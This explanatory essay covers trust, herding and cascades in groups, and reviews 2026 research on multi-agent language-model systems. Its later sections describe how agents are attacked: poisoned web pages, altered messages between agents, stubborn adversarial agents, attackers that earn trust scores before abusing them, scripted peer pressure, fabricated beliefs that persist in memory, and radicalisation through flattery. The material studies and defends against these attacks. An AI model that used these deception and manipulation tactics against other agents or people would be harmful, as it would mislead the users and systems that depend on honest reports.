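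Suppose 1,000 stations stand around a lake. Each one exchanges estimates with its two neighbours and with headquarters, and everybody trusts all their contacts equally. When trust is mutual and equal, an agent's influence is its number of contacts divided by the total for the group. Headquarters has 1,000 contacts and each station has 3, so headquarters has an influence of 1,000/4,000, or a quarter. With a million stations it would still be a quarter. If headquarters starts out 40 centimetres too high, the final estimate will be about 10 centimetres too high. If the initial estimates are all equally accurate, the final estimate is no more accurate than a plain average of 16 of them.

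This can happen even if listeners trust headquarters only a little. If every station places at least a share α of its trust in headquarters, then headquarters has at least α/(1 + α) of the total influence. For example, a tenth of everyone's trust gives it at least an eleventh of the influence. The same problem arises if a small group receives such a share of everyone's trust, even if only through intermediaries.

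These agents never correct for hearing the same information several times, yet a large group of them can still find the truth as long as no agent gets too much of the attention. Repetition does the most damage when it favours the same few sources. Golub and Jackson find that how fast a group reaches consensus is unrelated to whether the consensus is accurate, so you can't tell from the speed of agreement whether a few sources had too much influence. No pattern of trust helps if all the stations have the same faulty gauge, because their errors are then not independent.

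### Why copying stops paying

So far every agent has had some evidence of its own. But agents may stop gathering evidence if it takes effort, and Bikhchandani and colleagues note in their survey that being able to watch others weakens the incentive to gather it. The anthropologist Alan Rogers showed in 1988 how far this can go.

Suppose that every morning each ambulance crew needs to know which road is open. A crew scores 10 points for taking the open road. It can check for itself, which always gives the right answer but uses up 2 points, so crews that check score 8. Or it can copy the road that a randomly chosen crew took the day before, which uses up no points. Each night there is a 10 per cent chance that yesterday's right answer becomes wrong.

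| Share of crews that copy | How often copiers are right | What copiers earn | What checkers earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| almost none | 90% | 9.0 | 8 |
| 50% | 82% | 8.2 | 8 |
| 56% | 80% | 8.0 | 8 |
| 90% | 47% | 4.7 | 8 |

The first copiers do well because they nearly always copy a crew that checked. As copying spreads, copiers increasingly copy each other, and the information they get may be many days old. Crews keep switching to copying as long as it earns more than checking, so the share of copiers settles at about 56 per cent, where both earn 8. Every crew would also earn 8 if copying were impossible. Copying therefore spreads because it benefits those who do it, but ends up leaving the group no better off, a result known as Rogers' paradox.

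The group would do slightly better, averaging about 8.2, if only a third of the crews copied. But the copiers would then earn more than the checkers, so more crews would start to copy. The same free-riding kept the ten crews with a shared deadline from checking the river.

The usual reply to Rogers is that his copiers are unusually simple, since real agents don't have to choose between always copying and always checking. A crew might copy first and check only if the copied road turns out to be closed. Even if every crew does this, they all end each day knowing which road is open, so a copied answer is right 90 per cent of the time the next morning. If a crew loses 1 by finding the road closed and 2 more by checking, the average crew earns 10 − 0.1 × 3, or 9.7. The strategy depends on noticing mistakes, which is easy at a closed road but hard with a wrong figure in a report.

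Another reply to Rogers' result is that copying can make checking easier or more accurate. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson argued in 1995 that the result holds as long as copiers gain only by avoiding the effort of learning for themselves. A crew that starts from yesterday's map and checks just one bridge also adds to what others found, so later crews can start from a better map.

Agents can also choose whom to copy. Pozzi's *From Individual Trust to Collective Knowledge* simulates agents that can look for an answer themselves, ask another agent, or keep the answer they have. Some are much better at finding answers than others. Credulous agents became more likely to consult a source each time they consulted it, whether or not it was right. Towards the end of each problem, 64 per cent of these agents held the right answer in groups of five, but only 24 per cent did in groups of 100, because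 the agents who were good at finding answers spent less time looking. When agents increased their trust only in sources that had been right, the good investigators mostly investigated, the others learned from them, and the figure for groups of 100 rose to 85 per cent.

Pozzi's agents track accuracy perfectly and without effort, which helps produce this result. But the best investigators sometimes did worse when everyone became more willing to trust accurate sources, because they investigated less and copied more, and selective copying works only while some agents are still investigating. In groups of 100 where new agents kept replacing old ones, fully trusting accurate sources gave 74 per cent, compared with 79 per cent when agents stayed partly sceptical of them, but the difference was not statistically significant.

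### Song charts made by people and by language models

We rarely know the probabilities for each agent's evidence in a real group, so it is hard to tell whether the group is in a cascade. One test is to run the same group several times. The results should be similar if members mostly use their own judgment, but if they follow one another, small accidents early in each run should lead to different results.

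In the 2006 Music Lab study, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts tested how seeing other people's choices affects which songs become popular. Participants could listen to and download 48 unfamiliar songs from an online market. In each of two experiments, the researchers assigned participants to one of nine worlds. In one world, participants couldn't see what others had done. In the other eight, they saw how many times earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Seeing these counts made the songs' success more unequal and less predictable, especially in the experiment that listed songs in order of popularity.

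Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, repeated the experiment with language models. They generated 48 new songs, so that no model could have learned the songs' popularity from its training data, and used only the titles and lyrics. Each agent received a description of a listener's age, gender, country and favourite genres. It saw all 48 titles, picked four, read their lyrics, and said whether it would recommend each song. Every recommendation added one to the song's count before the next agent took its turn.

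For each of 13 models, Hashemi and colleagues ran 17 worlds:

- one independent world of 1,440 agents, who saw no counts
- eight worlds of 720 agents with weak influence, where agents saw the counts but the titles were in random order
- eight worlds of 720 agents with strong influence, where the most recommended songs were also at the top of the list

That makes 12,960 agents per model and 168,480 in all. Each world contained copies of a single model.

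Hashemi and colleagues measured how far the agents moved from their independent choices by comparing each song's share of the recommendations with its share in the independent world. They used Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of shares are identical and grows as they differ more. The models' average divergence was about nine times that of the people in Music Lab under weak influence and about four times under strong influence. The ratio fell because people's divergence rose proportionally more than the models' when the songs appeared in order of popularity.

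Under weak influence, models that don't reason before answering diverged 2.4 times as much on average as models that do. Under strong influence, they diverged 3.2 times as much. GPT-5 came close to the human figure under strong influence, while Gemma 3 4B, a small model, diverged more than eight times as much as people did. Models that scored higher on a general index of capability diverged less, with a correlation of −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence. The correlation under weak influence fell just short of statistical significance.

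Outcomes also differed between worlds. In the independent world, random halves of the population gave almost the same shares, so the models' choices were stable when they worked alone. With counts visible, the difference between parallel worlds was more than twice as large for non-reasoning models as for people, but only modestly larger for reasoning models than for people. Under strong influence, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly more predictable than people.

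Much of this variation came from the agents who happened to go first. The table shows how closely a song's popularity correlated with its share in the independent world and with its share among the first 30 agents in its own world. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match. For the second comparison, popularity includes only the choices made after those first 30.

| | Weak: independent share | Weak: first 30 agents | Strong: independent share | Strong: first 30 agents |
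|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.740 | 0.316 | 0.557 | 0.723 |
| GPT-5 | 0.885 | 0.823 | 0.815 | 0.889 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.741 | 0.947 | 0.779 | 0.858 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.305 | 0.792 | 0.118 | 0.998 |
| Average of 5 reasoning models | 0.738 | 0.878 | 0.689 | 0.882 |
| Average of 8 non-reasoning models | 0.487 | 0.866 | 0.336 | 0.932 |

In Gemma 3 4B's ranked worlds, the first 30 agents almost completely determined the chart, and the other 690 reproduced it. Among people, early choices predicted later ones better than the songs' appeal did, but only when the songs were listed by popularity.

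People also corrected themselves over time. Hashemi and colleagues split each world's history in half and checked whether later choices were closer to the independent ranking than earlier ones. People's later choices were closer in 15 of 16 worlds, and their average correlation with that ranking rose from 0.633 to 0.773 under weak influence and from 0.575 to 0.660 under strong influence. The models moved closer in some worlds and further away in others, and under strong influence their average change was near zero. Being less open to influence didn't guarantee recovery, though the models might still have recovered if the worlds had run longer.

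The cascade model explains part of this. A song that falls behind early gets few readers, and an agent who never opens its lyrics can't find out that it is good. When agents could pick 12 songs instead of 4, average divergence under strong influence fell from 1.19 to 0.75, which fits this explanation. But the agents also saw the counts while deciding whether to recommend a song they had just read, so the counts could have affected their judgment of songs as well as their choice of which to read.

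The comparison with people is only qualitative. People listened to music and decided what to download, while the models read lyrics and decided what to recommend. People chose how many songs to try, and those in the weak-influence experiment saw the songs in a grid rather than a list. People also strongly preferred songs near the top of a list, even when its order was random, but most of the models did not. Some of people's apparent herding under strong influence may therefore have been reluctance to scroll, in which case the true gap between people and models would be wider. Hashemi and colleagues say that only a human experiment with the same materials could show how much of the difference comes from the models.

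Comparisons between models don't have this problem, because every model did the same task. They suggest that herding on simple choices will decline as models improve, and all 13 models are already behind the current best. Hashemi and colleagues also expect herding to decline, but warn that harder tasks, direct persuasion and rewards for conforming could increase it.

Choosing songs also differs from finding the open road because there is no fact about which song is best. The independent ranking records only what the same model's agents prefer when they work alone. The agents had to decide what to recommend to others, and a song's popularity is reasonable evidence for that. An agent that gives it some weight isn't making an error, even if the group's chart ends up depending on 30 early choices. On questions of fact, following others can lead a group to a false belief, and Shu's code judges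 moved towards majorities that Shu had generated at random. But a group can also check a factual belief against what happens, which it can't do with a matter of taste. Sooner or later an ambulance reaches the water, and if its crew radios back, the crews behind it no longer have to guess from the map.

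## When the trusted source is manipulated

A crew that radios back from the water helps the others only if it tells the truth and nobody tampers with its message. Suppose the short road is flooded, and thieves who want the long road clear for their getaway arrange for the ambulance crews to hear that the short road is safe.

Unlike someone who makes an honest mistake, a deceiver can choose when to give a false report. Suppose a colleague gives a driver 100 reports. A false report would do her 1 unit of harm in 99 cases and 1,000 units in the remaining case. If he makes one honest mistake, equally likely to fall on any report, the expected harm is about 11 units. If he tells one lie and chooses the most harmful case, the harm is 1,000 units. He is right 99 times out of 100 in both scenarios, so a driver who uses his average reliability to decide whether to check a report will underestimate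 the danger when the stakes are highest. His good record also helps him deceive her because it persuades her not to check.

### Lies, planted evidence and altered messages

Her colleague may lie to her. Someone else may deceive him, for example by moving the markings on the river gauge, so that he honestly reports the wrong depth. Or someone may alter his message before it reaches her.

An agent's colleague breaks Demolombe's rule of sincerity if he lies to her, and the rule of credibility if a doctored gauge deceives him. An altered message breaks neither rule, because he never sent the report she received. Judging his character protects her only against his own lies. She may discover an alteration by asking him to repeat the message over another channel, but this won't expose a lie or a mistake, because he will repeat either one.

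False web pages can easily deceive AI assistants that search the web, just as the doctored gauge deceives the colleague. The Chinese news report *AI也会「以讹传讹」？* (机器之心, 2026) describes a demonstration by the state broadcaster CCTV in which industry insiders invented a smart wristband, the Apollo-9, and published promotional articles about it. Two hours later, an AI assistant described the wristband, citing an article from that day. After the insiders added fake reviews and rankings, two assistants placed it near the top of their recommendations, though nobody had tampered with the assistants themselves.

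An attacker can also steer a group of AI agents' decision by altering the messages between them. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which intercepting just one channel was enough.

### Saying more in order to be believed

A source can exploit a listener who is careful about expertise, as in the example of the lamp with two batteries. You believe that your own battery is good, and you trust the adversary who tested the lamp only to tell apart a bright light, a dim light and no light. The widening method of Hunter and Booth then gives these results:

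| What he reports | States that fit it | States after widening | What you then believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| His battery is dead | only yours is good; neither is | only yours; only his; neither | yours is good and his is dead |
| His battery works | both are good; only his is | both; only yours; only his | yours is good, with no opinion about his |
| Both batteries work | both are good | both | both are good |

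He therefore has a reason to say that both batteries work, even if he believes his own is good and only wants to convince you of that.

Hunter and Booth call a method non-manipulable if a source who can't convince you of p by stating p can't do it with any other consistent statement. They prove that their method can fail this test. If you would newly accept a source's denial of p, their method guarantees that some consistent statement from that source would convince you of p. If the method were non-manipulable, stating p would have to be enough, so you would accept "my battery works" from anyone whose "my battery is dead" you would accept, but in the lamp example you don't. The problem disappears if you trust the source about everything, because the source can then just state p. It also disappears if you trust the source about nothing, because the source then can't influence you.

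They regard this result as neither surprising nor undesirable, since trusting somebody to draw a distinction means accepting what follows from it. That is reasonable if the source is honest. But an adversary who saw a dim light can still tell you that both batteries work, and the method cannot represent his motive for lying. It represents what he can tell apart, but you also need to know how likely he is to report it truthfully.

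### The most that a report can be worth

Suppose the driver thinks that her colleague is honest with probability h. If he isn't, he radios "safe" whatever he sees. If he is honest, he is right with probability a. By Bayes' rule, his report of "safe" multiplies the odds that the road is safe by

(ha + 1 − h) / (h(1 − a) + 1 − h)

If a is 0.9 and his honesty is certain (h is 1), this factor is 9. If h is 0.95, the factor falls to about 6.2, and a driver who started out 30 per cent confident ends up 73 per cent confident instead of 79.

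Even if he never makes an honest mistake, the factor can't exceed 1/(1 − h), which is 20 when h is 0.95. Improving his accuracy therefore helps less and less. Raising accuracy from 0.9 to 0.99 would increase the factor from 9 to 99 for a source that was certainly honest, but only from 6.2 to 16.6 for this one.

A long record of correct reports can raise her estimate of a, but it doesn't necessarily raise h. The record is evidence against deceivers who would have lied by now, but it can't distinguish an honest man from a patient deceiver who tells the truth until the important night. She may also need to lower h on nights when somebody has much to gain from misleading her. If h is 0.5, a report of "safe" can at most double the odds.

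The doubt affects only reports that a deceiver would want to make. Under these assumptions, if the colleague radios that the road is flooded, he must be honest, so his report lowers the odds that the road is safe by the full factor of 9. The driver can therefore be wary of him when he reports "safe" and still take his warnings at face value.

More sources don't remove the limit if one person could control them all. Suppose several colleagues look at the river independently, but there is a 5 per cent chance that the thieves have taken over the radio network and make every message read "safe". Two reports of "safe" multiply the odds that the road is safe by 13.8 and three by 14.6, but ten multiply them by only 7.6. Beyond a certain point, further agreement should make her more suspicious, because ten honest colleagues who are each right nine times in ten would all report "safe" on just 35 per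 cent of safe roads, whereas a captured network would always produce ten such reports.

### One agent that never changes its mind

A manipulated agent can also mislead a group by repeating its position and never giving way. In idw's press release *When Stubbornness Becomes a Security Problem* (September 2026), Samira Abedini compares this to a neighbour who keeps insisting that you make noise at night. She imagines an open network of agents from different companies, where one company sets up its agent to steer the group towards a decision that suits the company. The agent uses only the ordinary channels and doesn't change anyone's instructions.

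Abedini and colleagues describe such groups with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which extends DeGroot's model of agents that repeatedly average their neighbours' opinions. Each agent also stays attached to its first opinion. Its opinion in the next round is

γ × first opinion + (1 − γ) × [α × current opinion + (1 − α) × average of its neighbours' opinions]

The average gives more weight to neighbours the agent trusts more. The number γ measures the agent's attachment to its first opinion, and α measures its reluctance to move from its current one.

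If one agent never updates and γ is zero for everyone else, all the agents connected to it eventually adopt its opinion. This happens even if they give it very little weight, because each round moves them slightly towards its opinion and nothing moves them back.

If the others have some attachment to their first opinions, they settle on a compromise. Each agent's final opinion gives weight ψ to its neighbours' opinions and the rest to its own first opinion. The stubborn agent's power depends on ψ and on its position. It may be at the hub of a star, where every message passes through it, at one of the star's points, or in a group where all the agents talk to each other. The table gives the model's results for six agents that give all their neighbours equal weight. Its last column shows how often a stubborn agent succeeded in experiments with language models.

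| Position of the stubborn agent | Its average weight in the others' final opinions if ψ is 0.8 | ψ needed for it to control over half of the group's average opinion | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Everyone connected | 0.44 | 0.77 | 0.33 |
| Point of a star | 0.28 | 0.87 | 0.24 |

When a stubborn agent has to compete for attention, its influence shrinks towards zero as more honest agents join the group, unless it keeps a fixed share of everyone's attention. Adding honest agents gives much less protection against a stubborn hub, because each of them still hears only the hub.

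Abedini and colleagues tested six language models on 200 multiple-choice questions about common sense and choosing software tools. They gave one agent a wrong answer to defend for ten rounds. They then counted the agents that started with the right answer and ended with a wrong one, using only questions that all the honest agents got right without an attacker. The measured success rates in the table are averages over the six models. These rates aren't the same quantity as the weights, but both put the positions in the same order.

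When fitted to the first part of each discussion, the model also predicted the agents' stated probabilities in the last three rounds, explaining between 77 and 97 per cent of the variation, depending on the language model and the questions. *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (2026), which builds on the same model, infers that such a group's answer is a weighted average of its members' starting beliefs.

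The equations don't represent whether an agent is lying, so an honest agent that refuses to reconsider a mistake has the same effect as an attacker. A stubborn agent that happens to be right improves the group. An agent's persistence is therefore poor evidence about its motives.

### Earning trust in order to misuse it

Abedini and colleagues also tested whether track records protect a group. Before the main questions, every agent answered ten test questions, and the system gave it a trust score equal to the square of its accuracy, so an agent with eight correct answers scored 0.64. The system attached these scores to the agents' messages and instructed the listeners to rely on them above all. It didn't update the scores.

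The table shows the attacker's success rate without trust scores, with scores when the attacker also defended wrong answers in the test, and with scores when it answered the test correctly.

| Model | No trust scores | Attacker wrong in the test | Attacker right in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.83 |
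| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.46 |

Trust scores helped against an attacker that was careless about its record. Against a patient attacker, every group did much worse than it would have with no information about records. GPT-OSS-120B was one of the hardest models to mislead without scores and became the easiest to mislead with them. The listeners followed their instructions correctly, but they took a test of the attacker's ability as evidence of its honesty.

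Abedini and colleagues acknowledge that this was a worst case, because the attacker knew which questions were the test. In practice, a deceiver might have to guess, but it can often guess well because low-stakes work usually comes first.

### Overwriting what an agent knows

A group of deceivers can get an agent to give up answers it knows. Xu, An and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, asked 13 models 4,838 questions, first alone and then after a scripted group had argued for a wrong answer. They compare the result to the Mandela effect, in which many people share the same false memory, such as that Nelson Mandela died in prison in the 1980s.

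They measured how many originally correct answers became wrong, both immediately and after the agent had summarised the conversation and answered again from the summary. With a group of undifferentiated peers, GPT-5 lost 27 per cent of its correct answers immediately but only 3 per cent when working from the summary. Claude 3.5 Haiku lost 53 per cent immediately and 49 per cent from the summary. An agent that abandons a correct answer under pressure may therefore recover it later, but some models store the false answer.

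The study also used groups whose members played different roles, such as an expert and a doubter who is eventually persuaded. For most models, these groups were more persuasive at first. The long-term figures for these groups are less reliable. GPT-5 supposedly lost only 1.7 per cent of its correct answers, yet its overall error rate rose from 18 to 39 per cent. Losing so few correct answers could have raised the error rate to at most about 19 per cent.

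The influence of groups of this kind peaked at six agents, and with nine or more the agent's error rate fell below its rate when working alone. Xu, An and colleagues suggest that a large, well-coordinated group looks like a conspiracy, although they didn't test this explanation directly. It would fit the example of the captured radio network. In groups without assigned parts, influence levelled off at about seven agents.

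### False beliefs that outlast their source

Deceivers can also plant beliefs about things an agent has never heard of. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) put one fabricator among five honest agents. The fabricator promoted an invented claim of the form "X is a Y". In each of ten rounds, the agents searched a simulated web, exchanged messages and updated their private memories. The fabricator published an article supporting the claim every round, and so did any honest agent that accepted it.

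Yu and colleagues tested this with 540 claims, ten models and three patterns of communication. When asked alone, the models accepted between 0 and 9.1 per cent of the claims. After ten rounds, honest agents accepted between 33.7 and 96 per cent. Averaged over the three patterns, Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 35 per cent, Claude Opus 5 40, GPT-5.5 50, Gemini 2.5 Flash 88 and Qwen3-32B 94.5. Larger models weren't consistently safer, since Qwen3-8B accepted 85 per cent, less than the much larger Qwen3-32B.

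Some of this acceptance is reasonable. The simulated web started with 1,618 background pages, none of which mentioned the invented things, so everything an agent could find about them supported the claim. Someone who reads several articles about a new wristband, and none that dispute them, would normally conclude that it exists. But the four Qwen models also accepted 82 per cent of the claims that Yu and colleagues had designed to be impossible, compared with 98 per cent of the most plausible ones. They accepted 72 per cent of false claims in mathematics, where an agent could sometimes have worked out the answer itself.

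For most models, who talked to whom made little difference to the final figures, probably because the fabricator could reach everyone through the shared web. In the experiments with stubborn agents, by contrast, an attacker's position mattered a great deal. The shared web also encouraged double counting, since one fabricator's articles could fill a page of search results and look like several sources.

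In a further test with two small models, Yu and colleagues removed the fabricator after five rounds but left its articles and the agents' memories in place. Five rounds later, average acceptance had changed by less than one percentage point at every level of plausibility. A little new evidence can break a cascade, but nobody supplied any in this test. Yu and colleagues suggest that the existing articles and memories may have sustained the false beliefs. Honest agents that still accepted a claim could also keep publishing articles supporting it.

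The false beliefs also affected later advice. According to 机器之心, the researchers took 260 of the claims and asked the honest agents for three recommendations in a relevant category. The nonexistent item appeared in 13 to 76 per cent of the lists, depending on the model and the way it answered. Qwen3-32B recommended such items in 76 per cent of cases from what it already had and in 73 per cent after searching the web again. The new search covered the same contaminated pages, so it was not a useful check.

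Stored material can also cause harm after a delay. *Ces agents IA repèrent le piège… puis tombent quand même dedans* (Adrien, 2026) describes a stress test called Emergence World, in which 80 agents spent 16 days in eight virtual worlds. In every world that received false information, some agents acted on it or published it before checking it. In one case, agents consulted a malicious address about 46 hours after saving it to memory. A test immediately after the attack could have missed this.

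### Pushing an agent further in its own direction

A manipulator can use a belief an agent already has, by encouraging the agent to hold it more strongly and do more for it. *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) tested this with conversations between two copies of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. One copy played a person, using one of 3,309 profiles from an American social survey. The other tried to make that person's views more extreme over 30 turns.

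In Seckin and colleagues' resonance condition, the influencer promoted a belief that already mattered to the character, such as the value of time outdoors. In the persuasion condition, it promoted a belief the character cared little about, such as that mountains are more inspiring than beaches. Each condition had a control in which the influencer discussed the same belief neutrally. Every five turns, the character reported how important the belief was, how it felt about supporters and opponents, and how much money and time it would give. It also reported whether it would join a protest that might turn violent or go to war for the belief.

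Both kinds of influence raised all six measures above the controls, and resonance raised them more. The effect of persuasion on support for violent protest was small and appeared only after about ten turns. Resonance also strengthened related beliefs that the influencer hadn't targeted, while an unrelated belief changed little. Seckin and colleagues tried several tactics, including flattery, emotional support and unverified claims. All of them worked, and none was best on every measure.

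These answers may overstate how far the agents' views changed. The instructions gave the influencer, but not the neutral partner, large commitments of money and time, so a character could have reported higher figures partly because it had just heard high ones. Resonance also had an advantage at the first measurement, although subtracting the controls should have removed any difference that existed before the influencing began. Slight changes to the question about war also changed the results. A second small model, Qwen3-8B, gave similar results overall, but Qian's debates suggest that newer models hold their positions more steadily on opinion questions.

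The study is still a useful warning about agents that act for a particular person. An agent that has learned its user's opinions can meet a source that agrees with all of them, and people without feedback tend to trust such sources more. Agreement and praise add no evidence for a belief, so they shouldn't strengthen it. In this experiment they also increased what the character was willing to spend, so a manipulator could influence its goals without telling it anything false.

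### Whether more trust brings both success and exposure

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) propose a general law, the Trust-Vulnerability Paradox, in *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. They claim that when agents trust one another more, they complete more tasks but also expose more sensitive information. Later work such as *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (2026) starts from this paradox.

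In their experiments, which covered 19 scenarios and 1,488 conversations, one agent held secrets and another asked it for help. They set the first agent's trust in the second to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, and counted how often it revealed more than the task required. In the main set-up, raising trust from 0.1 to 0.9 increased this rate from 5 to 41 per cent for GPT, from 12 to 50 for DeepSeek, from 13 to 56 for Qwen and from 5 to 71 for Llama-3-8B.

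These figures support the claim about exposure, but some of the increase was built into the design, because higher trust partly meant looser rules about what to refuse and how much detail to give. The pattern also didn't hold in every scenario. In one, DeepSeek's rate fell from 80 to 40 per cent as trust rose.

The experiments don't support the claim about success. The reported success rates for Llama-3-8B (5, 22 and 71 per cent) are identical to its exposure rates. The graph meant to show success plots exposure, and the paper defines no separate measure of whether an agent completed its task. The idea itself is also flawed, because anything an agent reveals beyond what a task requires can't be what completes the task. A proper test would count completed tasks and unnecessary disclosures separately.

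Simple arithmetic shows that deferring can make an agent more successful and also expose her to deception. Suppose the driver is right about roads 70 per cent of the time on her own, and her colleague is right 90 per cent of the time when nobody interferes. On one trip in twenty, a deceiver makes sure that the colleague's report is false. If she always defers, she is right 85.5 per cent of the time, which is more often than on her own, but she is misled whenever the deceiver interferes.

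Whether she should accept that exchange depends on which trips the deceiver chooses. Suppose she loses 1 from a mistake on an ordinary trip and 20 from a mistake on a trip where he interferes. On average, she then loses 1.10 per trip if she always defers and 0.59 if she always relies on her own judgment. If she can recognise the trips where a mistake would lose her 20, she does best to decide those herself and defer on the rest, which reduces her average loss to 0.40.

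## Keeping the benefit of trust while limiting the damage

The driver did best when she made her own decisions about the most dangerous trips and deferred on the rest, but that works only if she can tell which trips are dangerous. Developers of AI teams have other options, such as having agents check one another's work or limiting what an agent may do based on someone else's report.

### Checking at each handover

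Suppose a piece of work passes through n agents, and each one introduces an error with probability e. A checker at each handover catches a share v of the errors, which the team then corrects. If the errors are independent, and a single uncaught error spoils the result, the result is correct with probability

(1 − e(1 − v))^n

The table gives this probability when e is 0.05.

| Number of agents | No checks | Checks catch half the errors | Checks catch nine in ten |
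|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 88% | 98% |
| 10 | 60% | 78% | 95% |
| 20 | 36% | 60% | 90% |

Checks that catch half the errors therefore let a team use about twice as many agents at the same risk. The formula leaves out false alarms, which waste work and can replace a correct result with a wrong one.

If the agents tend to go wrong on the same jobs, this does little harm. Mittal (2026) points out in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* that the overall chance of failure can't exceed the sum of the chances at each step, however the errors are related. For ten agents with checks that catch half the errors, that sum is 10 × 0.025 = 0.25, so at least 75 per cent of results are correct, compared with 78 per cent if the errors are independent.

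Correlation between an agent's errors and its checker's does more harm. Suppose half of the agents' errors fall in the checker's blind spot, perhaps because the same company trained both on the same data. If the checker catches 80 per cent of the other errors, it catches only 40 per cent overall (v = 0.4), and a team of ten is right 74 per cent of the time. Adding a second copy of the checker raises this to 77 per cent, and adding more copies can't raise it above 78 per cent. Adding a different checker that also catches 40 per cent of errors, but has unrelated blind spots, raises it to 83 per cent.

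Different models seem to find somewhat different errors. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), pairs of reviews by the same model shared 52 to 62 per cent of their findings, while pairs by different models shared 37 to 46 per cent. Some of that gap could arise because one model reports more problems than another. Giving the same model a different context made no clear difference to the overlap.

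A stronger model isn't necessarily a good checker either. When He and colleagues let GPT-4o overrule the majority in split debates, it corrected 70 wrong decisions but overturned 94 right ones. They attribute the errors to blind spots that GPT-4o shares with the debaters, though a judge that simply overruled too readily would produce similar figures.

### When agents advertise their own skills

Checks can also affect which agents are available. Mittal considers agents that find one another in public directories, where an unreliable agent can advertise the same skill as a reliable one. The economist George Akerlof described a similar problem in 1970. Buyers who can't tell good used cars from bad ones ("lemons") pay only an average price, so owners of good cars stop selling. Similarly, a developer has no reason to pay for reliability that customers can't see.

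Mittal's remedy combines test tasks with known answers, signed results from outside testers, and records of past work. In the simplest version of the model, reliable agents pass the tests at no cost. Customers can then tell reliable agents from unreliable ones if faking a good result would cost the unreliable ones more than they would gain.

Mittal illustrates this with a simulation in which agents are right either 55 or 92 per cent of the time. When customers believed every advertisement, nearly all developers stopped paying for reliability, and a chain of five agents was right about 5 per cent of the time. With the remedy and a check that caught half the errors at each handover, the chain was right more than 80 per cent of the time.

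By the handover formula, checks alone would have raised the figure from 5 to 28 per cent, and better agents alone to 66 per cent. In this example, rewarding reliability helps more than catching errors afterwards. But Mittal chose all the probabilities and the simulation used no language model, so it illustrates the argument without measuring how large the benefit would be in practice.

### Answering before listening

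The simplest way to keep judgments independent is to have every agent commit to an answer before it sees anyone else's. The ambulance crews in the queue could have avoided a wrong cascade by radioing what each had seen. Committing first adds one round of answers, and the agents can still talk afterwards.

The order matters because discussion quickly reduces the variety of views. Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026), in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, gave 25 agents different roles and opinions and had them discuss four political questions for ten rounds. All the agents in a group ran on the same small model. For comparison, the same agents worked alone, rereading only their own earlier replies. The variance of opinions fell by 44 per cent on average among agents working alone and by 70 to 86 per cent in groups, depending on which agents could read each other's replies. In 53 of 108 groups,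 every agent that still took a side ended on the same one.

About two thirds of the fall in the groups' variance had happened by the second round, although agents working alone also changed most at that point. Fadel and colleagues tried three sets of instructions meant to preserve variety. All three helped in most runs, but mainly by making the groups take about one round longer to lose half their variance.

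In one of these methods, each agent gave a private reply as well as a public one. The public opinions took about a round longer than usual to lose half their variance, but the private ones converged as fast as before, so asking agents for their private views after a discussion is a poor substitute for asking beforehand. These questions have no correct answers, so losing variety didn't make the agents less accurate. But variety also matters when a team votes on a factual question, because its members' errors need to stay independent.

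An agent that has deferred can avoid misleading others if it reports its own impression separately. The driver would have given the short road a 30 per cent chance of being safe, and her colleague's report raised this to 79. Suppose another crew with no opinion of its own has heard the same report. If she radios only "79 per cent", that crew may count his report twice and reach 97. If she adds that she would have said 30 without him, the crew can combine the two sources correctly and reach 79.

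She should still act on the higher figure herself. The separate figure is for people who rely on her. Maintaining it takes some effort, because after a few conversations she may no longer know what she would have thought alone.

### Telling agents to stand firm

A developer could instead let agents see their peers' answers and instruct them not to give way. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, tested the downsides of this. They showed 23 open models unanimous peer answers, some wrong and some right. They measured resistance, which is how often a model keeps a correct answer when the peers are wrong, and receptivity, which is how often it replaces a wrong answer when the peers are right.

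Hussain and Nielbo tested five instructions for models that had to answer immediately. Every instruction that clearly improved resistance also reduced receptivity. The strongest previously published instruction raised resistance by 7.9 percentage points on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, but lowered receptivity by 15.3. At those rates, that instruction helps on balance only if the agent is right in about two thirds of its disagreements with such a group. Hussain and Nielbo wrote one of the five themselves to avoid this trade-off, but it had the same problem.

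Working through the question before answering did better, but only on subjects where the answer can be derived, such as mathematics and physics. There it raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. It changed neither by much when the answer had to be remembered. A derivation gives the model evidence that doesn't come from its peers, which an instruction to stand firm does not. Soffer and colleagues also found that step-by-step reasoning halved conformity, but that figure covers only cases where the peers were wrong, so we can't tell from it whether the models also became less willing to accept corrections.

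### Counting copies once

Agents can avoid double counting if each report includes its original source, so that the driver knows when her second colleague is only repeating what the first one said.

*LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tested whether language models use such information. In one example, several web pages state that the invented town of Veramoor was founded in 1204, but all of them trace back to an anonymous forum post whose author admits to guessing. GPT-4o-mini called the date "widely documented", while Claude Opus traced it to the guess.

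A model might reject such a claim just because the original post sounds unreliable. To rule this out, Jiao and colleagues wrote every page in the same neutral style and changed only two citation links, so the pages led back to either one origin or two independent ones. The table shows how many of 100 claims some of the models presented as established.

| Model | One shared origin | Two independent origins |
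|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 93 |
| o3 | 12 | 71 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 50 |
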